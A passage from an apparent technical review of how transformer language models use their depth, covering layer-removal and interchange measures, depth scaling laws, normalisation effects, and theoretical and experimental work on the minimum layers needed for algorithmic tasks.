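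Replacement is a poor test of whether a layer is dispensable. To first order, it changes the stream by g − f, so the altered model loses f and receives g twice. If f and g are orthogonal and equally long, g − f is about 1.4 times as long as f, and replacement changes the stream more than deletion does. The Qwen figures fit this. Deleting layer 17 raised the average loss by about 0.025 (the natural logarithm of 1.025), while even the mildest replacement caused a divergence of 0.171. These are different quantities, but the gap between them is large. A surplus second copy may also partly explain why copies of the centre layer harmed Llama2 more than an empty band did.

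Garcia argues that interchange is a better way to choose which layers to remove because a low interchange distance implies small cross-terms, which would make each layer's contribution nearly independent of the other's. The two layers that pull towards 8 are a counterexample, since they commute exactly despite large cross-terms. The two MLPs in the compiled program also show that an independent layer can still be unsafe to delete. Garcia offers no guarantee and relies on the pruning results.

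Those results are less clear-cut than they look in the table. In a separate run on Qwen3-8B, removing three randomly chosen layers raised perplexity by 17.2%, far less than removing the three chosen by replacement. The interchange figure of about 10% comes from a version that picks layers close together. A version that spreads them out gave 15.3%, only slightly better than random. Garcia also compared both distances with the damage from removing individual layers of Qwen3-8B, and replacement distance was the better predictor, with a rank correlation of 0.78 across pairs against 0.62 for interchange. Replacement ranks the whole stack fairly well but ranks poorly among the few layers that a pruning method would choose.

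The difference between the two distances grows during training. Garcia measured it in saved versions of two Pythia models and averaged it over neighbouring layers. The average rose unsteadily, from 0.035 before training to 0.263 at the end in Pythia-410M, and from 0.034 to 0.403 in Pythia-1.4B. Garcia attributes this to layers specialising, so that a copy of one can no longer replace another, while the order of neighbouring layers still matters little. Since the measure is a difference and not a ratio, it would also grow if training increased both distances in the same proportion.

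Garcia also trained two 152-million-parameter models from scratch, with different position encodings. The median ratio of interchange distance to replacement distance was 0.35 and 0.56 for neighbouring layers, but 1.16 and 1.24 for layers three positions apart. The ratios above 1 contradict Garcia's statement that interchange was never more disruptive than replacement in any model tested. They also count against pure ensemble averaging, in which interchange should do little harm however far apart the layers are. Interchanging layers three positions apart reverses the order of five pairs of layers, which must account for some of the increase. The ratios do not separate this effect from a real dependence between distant layers.

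## Comparing shallow and deep models

Deeper language models usually perform better. Csordás and colleagues found that depth predicted the scores of 132 models on a public leaderboard, even after controlling for the width of the residual stream and of the MLPs. The extra layers could be performing steps that a shallow model has too few layers to perform, or dividing the same work into smaller pieces. To find out which, researchers have measured what each layer of a deep model contributes and compared models of different depths.

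### Layer contributions in Llama 3.1 70B

Csordás and colleagues worked mainly with Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, and took most of their measurements on only ten problems from GSM8K. They chose mathematics because earlier work had found it the most sensitive to changes in the layers.

They first divided the length of each layer's output by the length of the stream it joins. This ratio was fairly steady through the first half of the model, fell sharply around the middle, especially for attention, and rose again in the last few layers. The cosine similarity between a layer's output and the stream was near zero in the first layer, mostly positive for a short stretch, and then mostly negative until the middle. The negative values suggest that those layers erase part of what the stream holds. The similarity became positive at the same point where the ratio fell and stayed positive through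 the second half, so the later layers mostly strengthen existing features.

The next test measures how much later layers depend on a given layer. The researchers ran the model normally, ran it again with layer s skipped, and computed for every later layer l

`‖u_l − ū_l‖ / ‖u_l‖`

where u_l is layer l's output in the normal run and ū_l its output in the altered one. If the output changes from (3, 4) to (3, 3), the ratio is 1/5. They took the maximum over all tokens and prompts, so that a dependence would show even if it were rare.

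Skipping a layer in the first half changed the later layers considerably, while skipping one in the second half changed them little. But the second-half layers mattered about as much as the others for the model's final probabilities, so they seem to make useful contributions that are mostly independent of one another. The logit lens is consistent with this, since its KL divergence from the final prediction starts to drop, and its top five tokens start to match the final ones, at about the same depth.

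A variant of the test skipped a layer only at positions up to a given token and measured the effect on later tokens. If layers in the second half of the model computed intermediate results that later tokens reused through attention, skipping those layers would affect the later tokens. Except for a few layers near the top, skipping them had almost no effect.

The architecture partly explains this. Layer 70's output at one position can reach later positions only through attention in layers 71 to 80, and the last layer's output cannot reach them at all. But that would produce a gradual decline towards the top, and Csordás and colleagues found a sudden decline in the middle. The later updates are also small, so removing one barely changes the next layer's input.

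Some layers in the same model do build on each other. To find them, the researchers subtracted one layer's output from the input of a single later layer, without letting the change spread any further. This had little effect for most pairs of layers but a strong effect for a few, some of them far apart. The pattern resembles that of induction heads, which depend on an earlier head's output.

The 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 showed a similar contrast between their first and second halves, and the smaller Qwen 3 models showed a weaker one. In Qwen 3 32B, however, the early layers hardly used each other's results from earlier positions. The model began combining information from those positions only around layer 40, and much of this happened in a single layer. So not all large transformers divide into a first half that composes and a second half that refines.

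### Matching the layers of two models

Csordás and colleagues also compared two models, Qwen 2.5 1.5B with 28 layers and Qwen 2.5 14B with 48. For every pair of layers, one from each model, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's residual stream from the smaller model's. If the larger model used its 20 additional layers for new computations, these maps should predict the residual stream at those layers poorly.

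They found that layers at the same relative depth matched best, so the middle of one model corresponded to the middle of the other. They conclude that the larger model is probably a stretched-out version of the smaller one, taking smaller steps towards the same result.

The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. Suppose a compiled program has two steps. A 6-layer model runs them in layers 2 and 4, and a 12-layer model runs them in layers 4 and 8. The two models' states would match at the same relative depth, even though each step takes only one layer in both. The match is evidence that the deeper model performs no additional steps, but it doesn't show how many layers each step takes.

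The measure could also miss new steps. It divides the prediction error by the length of the entire stream, so a new feature that makes up 1% of that length would hardly raise the measure. Csordás and colleagues tested only this pair of models, because training the maps took 80 GPU-days, and they say others should repeat the test on deeper models.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, covered more sizes with simpler measures. They looked for the layer at which a model switches from computing features to refining a prediction, and defined it in three ways:

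- the cosine similarity between updates and stream turns from negative to positive;
- the logit lens's KL divergence from the final prediction falls below half of its maximum;
- the overlap between the lens's top five tokens and the final top five first exceeds 0.3.

The table gives this point as a percentage of total depth, for base models on HellaSwag.

| Qwen 2.5 model | Layers | Cosine | KL divergence | Top-five overlap |
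|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B (Math version) | 28 | 61% | 75% | 86% |
| 7B (Math version) | 28 | 61% | 86% | 89% |
| 14B | 48 | 58% | 85% | 96% |
| 32B | 64 | 69% | 95% | 97% |

By the cosine measure, the switch moves from about layer 16 in the 28-layer models to layer 43 in the 64-layer one. If all four models carried out the same steps, one per layer, the switch would stay at about the same layer number. The shift is consistent with the linear maps.

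But the three measures give different estimates of how much of the network does the refining. In the 32B model, the estimate is 31% of the depth by the first measure but only 3% by the last. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the logit-lens measures are unstable. In a 1.5B model trained for long reasoning, the KL measure puts the switch at layer 1 on GSM8K, which is hard to believe when it puts the switch at layers 20 and 24 on the two other tasks.

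They found no consistent shift towards later layers as tasks got harder, from HellaSwag through GSM8K to problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. They also found no such shift in models trained to write out long chains of reasoning. They suggest that these models reason better by producing more text rather than by computing more deeply for each token.

### How update size and loss change with depth

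If models use their depth for smooth refinement or ensemble averaging, each layer should make a smaller change in a deeper model. Liu and colleagues tested this by measuring the angle between the residual stream before and after each layer on about two million tokens of web text.

In Pythia-410m, which has 24 layers, the first and last layers turned the residual stream by nearly 90°, while the middle layers each turned it by about 26°. When the researchers grouped tokens by their pattern of angles, 99.6% fell into a group that changed about evenly across the middle layers. The other 0.4% stopped changing early, and those the researchers checked were the first tokens of documents. Because the angles were measured for each token, the even pattern can't come from averaging over tokens that change abruptly at different layers.

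Comparing models of different depths is more informative than finding even steps within one model, since composition could also produce even steps if each layer added a different new feature of the same size. In Pythia models of increasing depth, the average angle in the middle layers fell roughly in proportion to 1/depth. If every layer added a new feature of equal length at right angles to all the others, the nth layer would turn the stream by about 1/√n radians, and the average would fall only as 1/√depth. Quadrupling the number of layers would then halve the average angle, rather than reduce it to a quarter as the observed trend implies. The deeper Pythia models are also wider, so depth may not be the only cause.

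Liu and colleagues then asked how loss depends on depth. They fitted the formula

`L = c_m/m^α_m + c_ℓ/ℓ^α_ℓ + c_D/D^α_D + L_0`

where m is the width of the model, ℓ its number of layers and D the number of training tokens. L_0 is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training data. The data came from the Chinchilla experiments, in which DeepMind trained many language models of different sizes. After leaving out the 40 points with the highest losses, mostly from early in training, they had 203 measurements.

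The fitted exponents were 0.98 ± 0.08 for width, 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth and 0.30 ± 0.01 for data, and the formula was off by 0.4% on average. Excluding the first and last layers from the count lowered the depth exponent to 1.1 ± 0.2. An exponent of 1 means that doubling the number of layers halves the part of the loss that depends on depth.

The result is less secure than its small error would imply, because the deeper Chinchilla models are also wider. Liu and colleagues find that depth ℓ grows roughly as m^0.67, where m is width. A term that falls as ℓ^−1.2 therefore falls as m^−0.8, which is close to the width term's m^−0.98, so the fit has difficulty separating the two. When the researchers refitted the formula to random resamples of the data, the depth exponent averaged 1.01 with a spread of 0.02. Resampling should roughly reproduce the original estimate and its uncertainty, but this spread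 is much narrower than the original ± 0.3 and hard to reconcile with it. Models that differ only in depth would give a cleaner test.

### Deriving the depth exponents

The exponent matters because the two forms of refinement should give different values. Both derivations start from the error e in the final residual stream. The gradient of the loss is zero at the best possible state, so a small error adds loss proportional to e².

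In ensemble averaging, e is the average of ℓ independent errors. If each has mean zero and variance σ², their sum has variance ℓσ², so the average of e² is ℓσ²/ℓ² = σ²/ℓ. The additional loss is therefore proportional to 1/ℓ.

In smooth refinement, a model's ℓ layers follow a curve in steps of length 1/ℓ. Suppose a value should follow s² as s goes from 0 to 1. The slope at s is 2s, so a step that uses this slope adds 2s/ℓ. The true increase is 2s/ℓ + 1/ℓ², so each step falls short by 1/ℓ². Over ℓ steps, the total error is 1/ℓ. Ten steps reach 0.90 instead of 1, and twenty reach 0.95. The loss scales with the square of the error, so it is proportional to 1/ℓ².

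All the errors in this example point the same way. If errors are instead independent from layer to layer, they add up to only √ℓ · 1/ℓ² = 1/ℓ^(3/2), and the loss is proportional to 1/ℓ³. Liu and colleagues expect this case once training has converged. Before that, each layer has not yet learned the right slope. The slope error is multiplied by the step length, so it adds an error proportional to 1/ℓ at each layer, as in averaging.

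| Mechanism | Error per layer | Total error | Additional loss | After doubling the depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, independent errors | 1/ℓ | 1/√ℓ | 1/ℓ | one half |
| Smooth, not converged, independent errors | 1/ℓ | 1/√ℓ | 1/ℓ | one half |
| Smooth, converged, errors in one direction | 1/ℓ² | 1/ℓ | 1/ℓ² | one quarter |
| Smooth, converged, independent errors | 1/ℓ² | 1/ℓ^(3/2) | 1/ℓ³ | one eighth |

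To check these predictions, Liu and colleagues trained "student" networks to reproduce the outputs of a deeper "teacher" network. The networks consisted of residual MLP blocks without attention. The teacher had 128 layers and the students had between 6 and 48. In one version, all the teacher's layers shared weights, so its state followed a smooth path. In the other, each layer had independent random weights, and the path was jagged.

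With the jagged teacher, the exponent stayed close to 1. With the smooth teacher, it was near 1 early in training and approached 3 by the end, provided that the target probabilities were fairly evenly spread. Giving the students a better stepping rule, with an extra evaluation halfway through each step, raised the exponent to about 4 for the smooth teacher but left it near 1 for the jagged one, as one would expect if only the smooth teacher's students were following a curve.

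An exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3 is far from 3, which counts against smooth refinement in a fully trained model but does not rule it out in one whose training is incomplete. When the smooth teacher's probabilities were concentrated on a few outputs, students learned so slowly that the exponent was still near 1 at the end of training. Language models could have an exponent near 1 for the same reason, because one continuation is much more likely than the rest for many of the tokens they predict.

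The weak correlation between neighbouring updates in Pythia counts against this possibility. Students of the jagged teacher had similarly weak correlations. But the angles between neighbouring updates were far from zero even in students of the smooth teacher. They were smaller than in the others, so the two mechanisms differ on this measure only in degree.

When layers average noisy estimates of the same thing, their updates can be only weakly correlated if the noise is large. If each update consists of a common part of length 1 and an independent error of length 3, the cosine between two updates is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. Over 24 layers, the common parts add up to 24 and the errors to about 3 · √24, or 14.7, so the average can still be useful.

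Liu and colleagues conclude that averaging is the likely explanation for most layers, though they say they cannot rigorously exclude other mechanisms. If one part of the loss is proportional to 1/m and another to 1/ℓ, where m is width and ℓ is depth, the best use of a given number of parameters is to increase width and depth together. Because the number of parameters is roughly proportional to m²ℓ, both parts of the loss would then fall in inverse proportion to its cube root, an exponent of 0.33, close to the 0.34 found in the original Chinchilla analysis.

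### Groups of layers with different functions

If layers form groups with different functions, as Liu and colleagues suggest, adding layers would mainly make the groups larger. A model with three groups of eight layers might become one with three groups of sixteen. Its loss would fall because averaging within each group would improve, but the third group would still depend on the second group's result.

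They illustrate this with causal tracing, a method that Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", a model should predict "Seattle". The researchers added noise to the embeddings of the landmark's name, which made the model fail. They then restored the original residual stream at one position after one layer and measured how much the probability of "Seattle" recovered.

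In Pythia-12B, restoring the stream allowed recovery at the landmark's name in an earlier group of layers and at "downtown" in a later group. This suggests that the model first retrieves information about the landmark and later uses it at the position where it must produce the answer. Published results for three other models, with 28 to 48 layers, also show two groups, whose extent grows roughly in proportion to depth.

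Within each group, recovery rose and fell from layer to layer without a clear trend. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that many layers hold noisy versions of the same information. The width of the regions doesn't support this, because the stream keeps whatever a layer writes. In the compiled 12-layer model that computes `is_x` in layer 3 and reads it in layer 9, restoring the stream at any point from layer 3 to layer 8 would repair the output, even though only layer 3 computes `is_x`. The fluctuations are the only evidence of redundancy, and they come from one prompt with one noise sample. The researchers tried six Pythia models, but the five smaller ones gave "Seattle" a negligible probability even without the noise.

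### When one layer cannot express an operation

None of this explains why training would produce many layers that do similar things. In *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling from Nonlinearity in Attention*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) offer a reason based on what a single attention layer can compute. They trained small transformers on two retrieval tasks in which the model sees a list of input vectors, each with a numerical label, and then a test vector without one. In the easy task, the test vector matches one of the inputs, and the model must copy that input's label. In the difficult task, the model must find the two inputs most similar to the test vector and output the average of their labels.

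One layer of ordinary softmax attention solved the easy task, and adding layers did not improve the result. During training, the layer learned query and key values large enough to sharpen the softmax until nearly all its attention went to the matching input. Tracr gets the same effect by multiplying attention scores by 100.

A sharper softmax does not help on the difficult task. Suppose the three best matches have similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the rest are far lower, and the target weights are 1/2, 1/2 and 0. If a layer multiplies the similarities by 10, the softmax weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the third input still contributes. If it multiplies them by 50, the weights are about 0.99, 0.01 and 0, so the second input nearly disappears along with the third. No multiplier works, because the gap between the first two inputs is as large as the gap between the second and the third.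 A layer can do better by comparing the vectors along particular directions, but any given directions will suit some lists more than others.

On this task, additional layers did reduce the loss, in proportion to 1/depth above a fixed floor. The design of the model makes the reason easy to work out. Each of the L layers reads the same unchanged list, and the output is the average of L separate predictions with errors e_1 to e_L. The expected squared error is

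`(1/L²) · E[ Σ e_l² + Σ e_l·e_k ]`

where E denotes an average over lists and the second sum runs over all pairs of different layers. Let A be the average squared error of a single layer, and C the average product of the errors of two different layers. There are L squares and L(L − 1) products, so

`loss = A/L + (L − 1)·C/L = C + (A − C)/L`

C measures the error that the layers share, and A − C measures how much their errors differ. With A = 5 and C = 1, the loss is 5 for one layer, 2 for four layers and 1.25 for sixteen, and it never falls below 1 however many layers are added.

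Peng and colleagues point out that this identity alone does not make loss fall as 1/L. A and C must also settle at different constants as depth grows, which they did in the experiments. If all the layers made identical errors, A would equal C and depth would not help. The fitted exponents were close to 1 however the researchers distributed the data's variation across directions.

Another test compared a one-layer model with a 256-layer model on 10,240 new lists. The one-layer model distributed its attention slightly better on the lists that suited it best, but it made much larger errors on the hard ones. The layers of the deeper model had learned different ways of comparing vectors, and when one layer selected the wrong inputs, others could compensate.

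These experiments suggest that layers average approximations of an operation when no single layer can express it exactly, and training can use additional layers as further approximations. An operation that fits into one layer, such as exact retrieval, needs only one.

The other way to handle such a step is composition. In principle, a program could find the two best matches by first ranking the similarities, much as `sort_unique` ranks numbers. The layers in the main experiments could not do this because they had no access to one another's results. They could use depth only for averaging, so the experiments do not show that training favors averaging over composition.

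Peng and colleagues also let each layer update the labels that the next one would read. Loss still fell with depth on the task with two matches, but on a version with sixteen it levelled off after a few layers. The researchers attribute this to the updates, which let the model correct its attention weights in few layers. Depth stopped helping once the layers could combine their operations into one that suited the task. Two other changes, a single stream for inputs and labels and separate value matrices for each layer, did little to change how loss fell with depth. The models still had no MLPs and did not process language, and the researchers do not claim that the same mechanism dominates in large language models.

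### Normalisation as a cause of weak later layers

Later layers might also contribute little because of where the model normalises its activations. Most current language models use Pre-LN, in which each sublayer normalises its input but adds its output to the stream without normalising the sum, so the stream tends to grow. Suppose every layer's output has length 1, and the stream has length 10 at an early layer and 100 at a late one. The early layer can turn the stream by about 0.1 radians and the late one by only 0.01. Each earlier layer's output also makes up a smaller share of the late layer's input, because normalisation divides the stream by its length. An output of length 1 accounts for a tenth of the early layer's input and a hundredth of the late layer's.

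Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) report in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* that nearly half the layers in Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen models are less effective than expected, and they attribute this to Pre-LN. In their analysis, the variance of the stream grows exponentially with depth, and the gradient through a deep layer's own computation becomes negligible. Csordás and colleagues add that later layers could compensate with larger weights, but that weight decay discourages this. If these explanations are right, the small corrections in later layers are partly a side effect of the design, and a different architecture trained on the same tasks might compose more.

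*When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) compares Pre-LN models trained with the same width but different depths. The deeper models ended with a higher variance in the last layer and used their layers less effectively.

The remedy that Sun, Song and colleagues propose is LayerNorm Scaling. *IMU-1* (2026), which describes a small language model that uses the method, gives the formula as

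`LN_l(x) = LayerNorm(x) / √l`

where l is the layer's number. This shrinks the inputs of later layers, and with them their outputs, so the stream grows more slowly. According to *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, the change improved training in models from 130 million to 7 billion parameters, and the authors attribute the gains to larger contributions from deep layers.

By a rough calculation, the scaling would not automatically make later layers contribute more. If the layers' outputs are independent and each has variance 1 without the scaling, the stream's variance before layer 64 is 63, and layer 64's output is about 13% as long as the stream. With the scaling, the variances are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and add up to about 4.7 before layer 64. Layer 64's output then has length 1/8, about 6% of the stream's. Any increase in later layers' contributions would have to come from what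 they learn during training.

*Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) tested whether LayerNorm Scaling and adding layers gradually during training make a model use its later layers more. On three measures of later-layer use, LayerNorm Scaling showed no benefit over the ordinary design, and it seemed to concentrate computation in earlier layers. Adding layers gradually increased the use of later layers in almost every comparison, with and without the scaling. A lower loss after a change in normalisation is therefore not enough to show that the model uses its depth differently. The results also suggest that Pre-LN alone does not determine the role of later layers, since a different training schedule changed it.

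The measurements by Hu and colleagues are further evidence that normalisation is not the only cause. Layer 25 comes after the switch to refinement in their 28-layer models but well before it in their 64-layer model, even though the residual stream has received the same number of updates by that layer in both. If accumulated outputs alone weakened later layers, their contributions would shrink gradually, but in Llama 3.1 70B they drop abruptly. Normalisation may limit how much a late layer can do, but something the model learns must determine where the change occurs.

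Newer designs also address the growth of the residual stream. *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (2026) replaces Pre-LN with a function that limits the stream's variance. *LayerRoPE* (2026) instead widens the stream, and compares models with up to 512 layers. Pre-LN models stopped improving after 256 layers and got worse at 512, while models with LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96. LayerRoPE had the lowest loss at every depth tested.

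The failure at 512 layers also limits how far the 1/depth rule can extend, since pure averaging would keep improving with depth, though more and more slowly. The failure may partly reflect the choice of learning rate. When the researchers tuned the rate separately for each method, LayerNorm Scaling still broke down with depth, but they do not name Pre-LN among the methods that broke down. The comparison measures loss, so it does not show whether the extra layers in the better models perform new steps or average more estimates.

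## Transformers trained on tasks whose steps are known

Nobody knows all the steps a language model must perform to predict the next word, so it is hard to tell whether an extra layer performs a new step. But for tasks such as checking brackets or reversing a string, researchers can work out how many operations have to run in sequence, train small transformers with more or fewer layers than that, and look for the operations inside them.

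### The minimum number of layers

Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang (2025) proved in *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* that the number of layers in one kind of transformer exactly matches the depth of C-RASP programs. C-RASP is a variant of RASP that combines information from different positions only by counting. The term `#[φ]` counts the positions, up to and including the current one, where the condition φ holds. A condition can test the token or compare sums of counts. A program's depth is the largest number of counts nested inside one another.

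A string of brackets is correctly matched if it meets two conditions:

`#[left] = #[right]`

`#[ #[left] < #[right] ] = 0`

The first has depth 1 and checks that the totals are equal. The second has depth 2. It counts the positions at which closing brackets outnumber opening ones, and requires that there are none. The string `)(()` passes the first test and fails the second:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
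|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left brackets so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Right brackets so far | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| More right than left? | yes | no | no | no |
| Number of "yes" so far | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In a transformer, attention in layer 1 compares the totals of left and right brackets, and MLP 1 marks the positions where right brackets outnumber left brackets. Attention in layer 2 then checks for marks.

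According to the theorem, transformers with k layers can recognise exactly the sets of strings that C-RASP programs of depth k define. It applies to transformers that have no position encodings and round numbers to a fixed precision except inside attention. A one-layer transformer of this kind therefore cannot recognise balanced brackets. A program of depth 1 can use only the current token and the count of each bracket so far, and these are the same at the end of `)(()` and `()()`, although only the second is balanced.

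Yang and colleagues also proved that every additional layer makes new tasks possible. Let L_k be the set of strings made of k alternating blocks of a's and b's, starting with a, so "aabbba" belongs to L_3. A transformer with k + 1 layers can recognise L_(k+1), but none with k layers can.

The proof assumes that a program of depth k recognises L_(k+1), and derives a contradiction by removing the program's counts one level at a time. If we draw a string as a path, moving right for each a and up for each b, then each innermost comparison is a straight line that divides the plane. There is a large rectangle that none of these lines crosses. By fixing the beginning and end of the string, the proof confines the rest of the path to this rectangle, where the innermost comparisons always have the same result. The proof can then replace them with simpler conditions, which lowers the depth by one. At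 depth 1, the program's result no longer depends on the order of symbols in the unfixed part of the string. But the same number of a's and b's can be arranged there to give either k + 1 or k + 3 blocks, so the program must be wrong about one of the two strings.

The theorem implies that if a task needs k layers and a model solves it with exactly k, deleting any layer must make the model fail on some strings, because only k − 1 layers remain. It does not imply this for a model with more than k layers.

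Independent operations can share a layer, as in Tracr's models, if the residual stream is wide enough to hold their results. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026) gives a sufficient width of about twice the number of variables in the program, and notes that storing the variables in nearly orthogonal directions might require less.

### Training at and below the minimum

To see whether training reaches these limits, Yang and colleagues trained models with 1 to 10 layers on L_3 to L_12. The training strings had 201 to 250 tokens, and the test strings had up to 400. At each position, the model had to give the set of tokens that could come next, and a string counted as correct only if the model was right at every position.

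This version of the task needs two fewer layers than recognising L_k, because the model only sees valid strings. In L_3, for example, the third block has begun if the current token is "a" and a "b" has already appeared, and checking this takes a single count. A model with k layers should therefore solve the task for L_(k+2) but not for L_(k+3).

| Layers | Hardest task the theory allows | Accuracy | Next task | Accuracy |
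|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L_3 | 100% | L_4 | 22% |
| 2 | L_4 | 100% | L_5 | 51% |
| 3 | L_5 | 100% | L_6 | 37% |
| 4 | L_6 | 100% | L_7 | 49% |
| 5 | L_7 | 100% | L_8 | 75% |
| 6 | L_8 | 95% | L_9 | 66% |
| 7 | L_9 | 95% | L_10 | 77% |
| 8 | L_10 | 96% | L_11 | 31% |
| 9 | L_11 | 96% | L_12 | 27% |
| 10 | L_12 | 62% | not tested | – |

Accuracy falls at the predicted point in every row that allows the comparison. It does not fall to zero, because the theorem only implies that a model with too few layers must get some strings wrong. The ten-layer model's 62% is a failure of training, since weights that solve the task exist. Models with more layers than they needed also did well, and all ten scored 100% on L_3. That score does not show which layer of the ten-layer model does the counting, or whether the counting is split across several layers.

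The minimum also depends on which operations are available. If a model could look up the previous token, two layers would be enough for any L_k. The first would copy the previous token to each position, and the second would count how often the symbol changes and check that the total is k − 1. Position encodings make such lookups possible, which is presumably why Yang and colleagues use a different family of languages to extend their result to transformers that have them.

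Weiss and colleagues had earlier tested a wider range of tasks. They used a RASP program for each task to work out how many layers and heads would be enough, then trained transformers of that size and smaller ones. When they removed a layer, they also tried doubling the heads and the width of the stream, to check that any drop in accuracy came from the missing layer and not from having fewer heads. The table gives average test accuracies.

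| Task | Layers, heads per layer | Predicted size | One layer fewer | One layer fewer, twice the heads | One head fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the input | 2, 1 | 99.9% | 23.1% | 41.2% | – |
| Count each token's occurrences | 1, 2 | 99.9% | – | – | 91.9% |
| Count distinct tokens with the same frequency | 2, 2 | 99.0% | 40.5% | 83.5% | 73.5% |
| Sort | 2, 1 | 99.8% | 99.0% | 99.9% | – |
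| List tokens by frequency | 3, 2 | 93.9% | 84.0% | 90.2% | 92.1% |
| Check one kind of bracket | 2, 1 | 99.3% | 96.9% | 96.4% | – |
| Check two kinds of bracket | 3, 1 | 99.7% | 98.8% | 94.1% | – |

Reversal is the clearest case of two composed steps. To reverse "abc", the first position has to fetch the third token, so it needs the length of the string. In the RASP program, a first head averages a marker that is 1 at the first position and 0 elsewhere, which gives 1/3. An MLP converts this into the length, 3, and computes where each position should attend. A second head then fetches the token. The trained model had both steps in the expected layers, and its second head worked the same way, but its first head concentrated on the last position instead of attending evenly.

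The sorting models did not need a second layer. Weiss and colleagues found fairly uniform attention in the one-layer models and concluded that they were counting how often each token occurs. With a small, fixed alphabet, those counts are enough for each position to compute its output. The two-layer program was correct, but training produced a shorter one. For brackets, removing a layer reduced performance only slightly, probably because few of the test strings depend on the second step.

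Weiss and colleagues also trained models on three of these tasks with an additional loss that rewarded attention patterns like those of the RASP programs. All reached more than 99% accuracy, and their attention patterns appeared to match those of the programs. Gradient descent can therefore produce the compiled arrangement, even for sorting, which models trained without this additional loss could do without that arrangement.

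### Following a chain of lookups

Some chains need far fewer layers than they have links. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, studied a task in which a model repeats the lookup of an induction head k times. One hop goes from a token to the position just after its most recent earlier occurrence. Take the sequence

`d e c d b c a b a`

and start from the last "a", at position 9. The previous "a" is at position 7, so the first hop leads to the "b" at position 8. The next hops lead to "c" at position 6, "d" at position 4 and "e" at position 2. A model that made one hop per layer would need five layers for this, because an induction head needs an earlier layer to copy the previous token to each position.

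The model can save layers by working from every position at once:

1. Layer 1 copies the previous token to each position.
2. Layer 2 uses these copies to find where each position's first hop leads, and stores a pointer to it.
3. Layer 3 goes to the position in the pointer and copies the pointer stored there, which gives two hops.
4. Layer 4 does the same again, which gives four.

| Pointer stored at | Position 9 | Position 8 | Position 6 | Position 4 |
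|---|---|---|---|---|
| After layer 2 (one hop) | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| After layer 3 (two hops) | 6 | 4 | 2 | – |
| After layer 4 (four hops) | 2 | – | – | – |

Each further layer doubles the number of hops a transformer can follow, so eight hops take five layers and 1,024 hops take twelve. Sanford and colleagues proved that a depth proportional to log k is sufficient for k hops, and reported that trained transformers had the same depth threshold and learned a similar mechanism.

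Their proof that fewer layers are not enough depends on an unproven conjecture about distributed computing. In their model, many machines with little memory alternate between working alone and exchanging messages. A transformer can simulate R rounds of this with R + 1 layers, and the machines can simulate a transformer in a number of rounds proportional to its depth. The conjecture is that such machines need about log N rounds to distinguish one ring of N points from two rings of N/2. If the conjecture is true, a transformer whose width is small relative to its input also needs logarithmic depth. But not all chains can be shortened this way. Yang and colleagues describe a result by Chen, Peng and Wu on applying k + 1 functions in sequence. A transformer with k layers can do this only if its width is impractically large, while one with k + 1 layers needs only a modest width.

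In the pointer model, no layer ends with three hops completed. A researcher who expected one hop per layer would look for three hops after layer 4 and find four. Layers 3 and 4 apply the same rule, so swapping them would do no harm, much as in a refining model. But deleting one of them would leave position 9 with a pointer to "c" instead of "e", which is wrong rather than approximate.

*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann et al., 2024) reports a closer match between layers and links in a six-layer transformer trained to find paths through trees. The input lists a tree's edges and names a goal. The model has to output the path from the root to that goal. For example, the edges might include 1→2, 2→4 and 4→7, with 7 as the goal. Layer 1 brings the two ends of each edge together at one position. Layer 2 finds the edge that ends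 in 7 and retrieves its parent, 4. Layer 3 retrieves 2, and layer 4 retrieves 1, the root. The path from the root to the goal therefore goes through 2, so 2 is the next node to output.

Each of these layers climbs one edge and depends on the result of the previous climb, so the depth of the model limits how far it can get from one starting point. The model partly overcomes this limit by climbing from other nodes at the same time, storing the results at other token positions and then joining the partial paths. Even here, the layer that performs the step "find the parent of node 4" can vary with node 4's distance from the start of the climb.

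### Turning trained weights back into programs

In these studies, researchers mostly started from a program and looked for signs of it in the model. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, developed a method that starts from the model instead. They trained small GPT-2-style models with one, two or four layers and extracted a program from each in three stages.

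1. They rewrite the model as a program in a new dialect of RASP. Every path that information can take through the attention heads gets its own variable. The rewriting is exact if each layer norm can be replaced with a linear function.
2. They learn which connections to cut. A cut connection supplies a constant instead of its usual signal. The training objective penalises both the number of connections that remain and the KL divergence from the original model's output.
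3. They replace the remaining matrices and MLPs with simple operations where possible, such as "select the previous position".

The first stage can produce very long programs. For the task of finding the most frequent token, the program from a one-layer model with four heads had 56 lines, and the program from a four-layer model had 16,201,616. After pruning, both had three lines: an attention head counts the tokens, a projection turns the counts into logits, and the softmax gives the prediction.

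Huang and colleagues counted a program as successful if it matched the model's answer at every relevant position on at least 90% of inputs. Success was closely related to whether the model could handle inputs longer than any it was trained on. They trained the models on inputs of length up to 50 and tested them on lengths up to 150.

| Tasks | Handled longer inputs | Program recovered |
|---|---|---|
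| 8 algorithmic tasks | yes | 8 |
| 3 algorithmic tasks (parity, binary addition, copying with repeated symbols) | no | 0 |
| 14 formal languages | yes | 9 |
| 3 formal languages | no | 0 |

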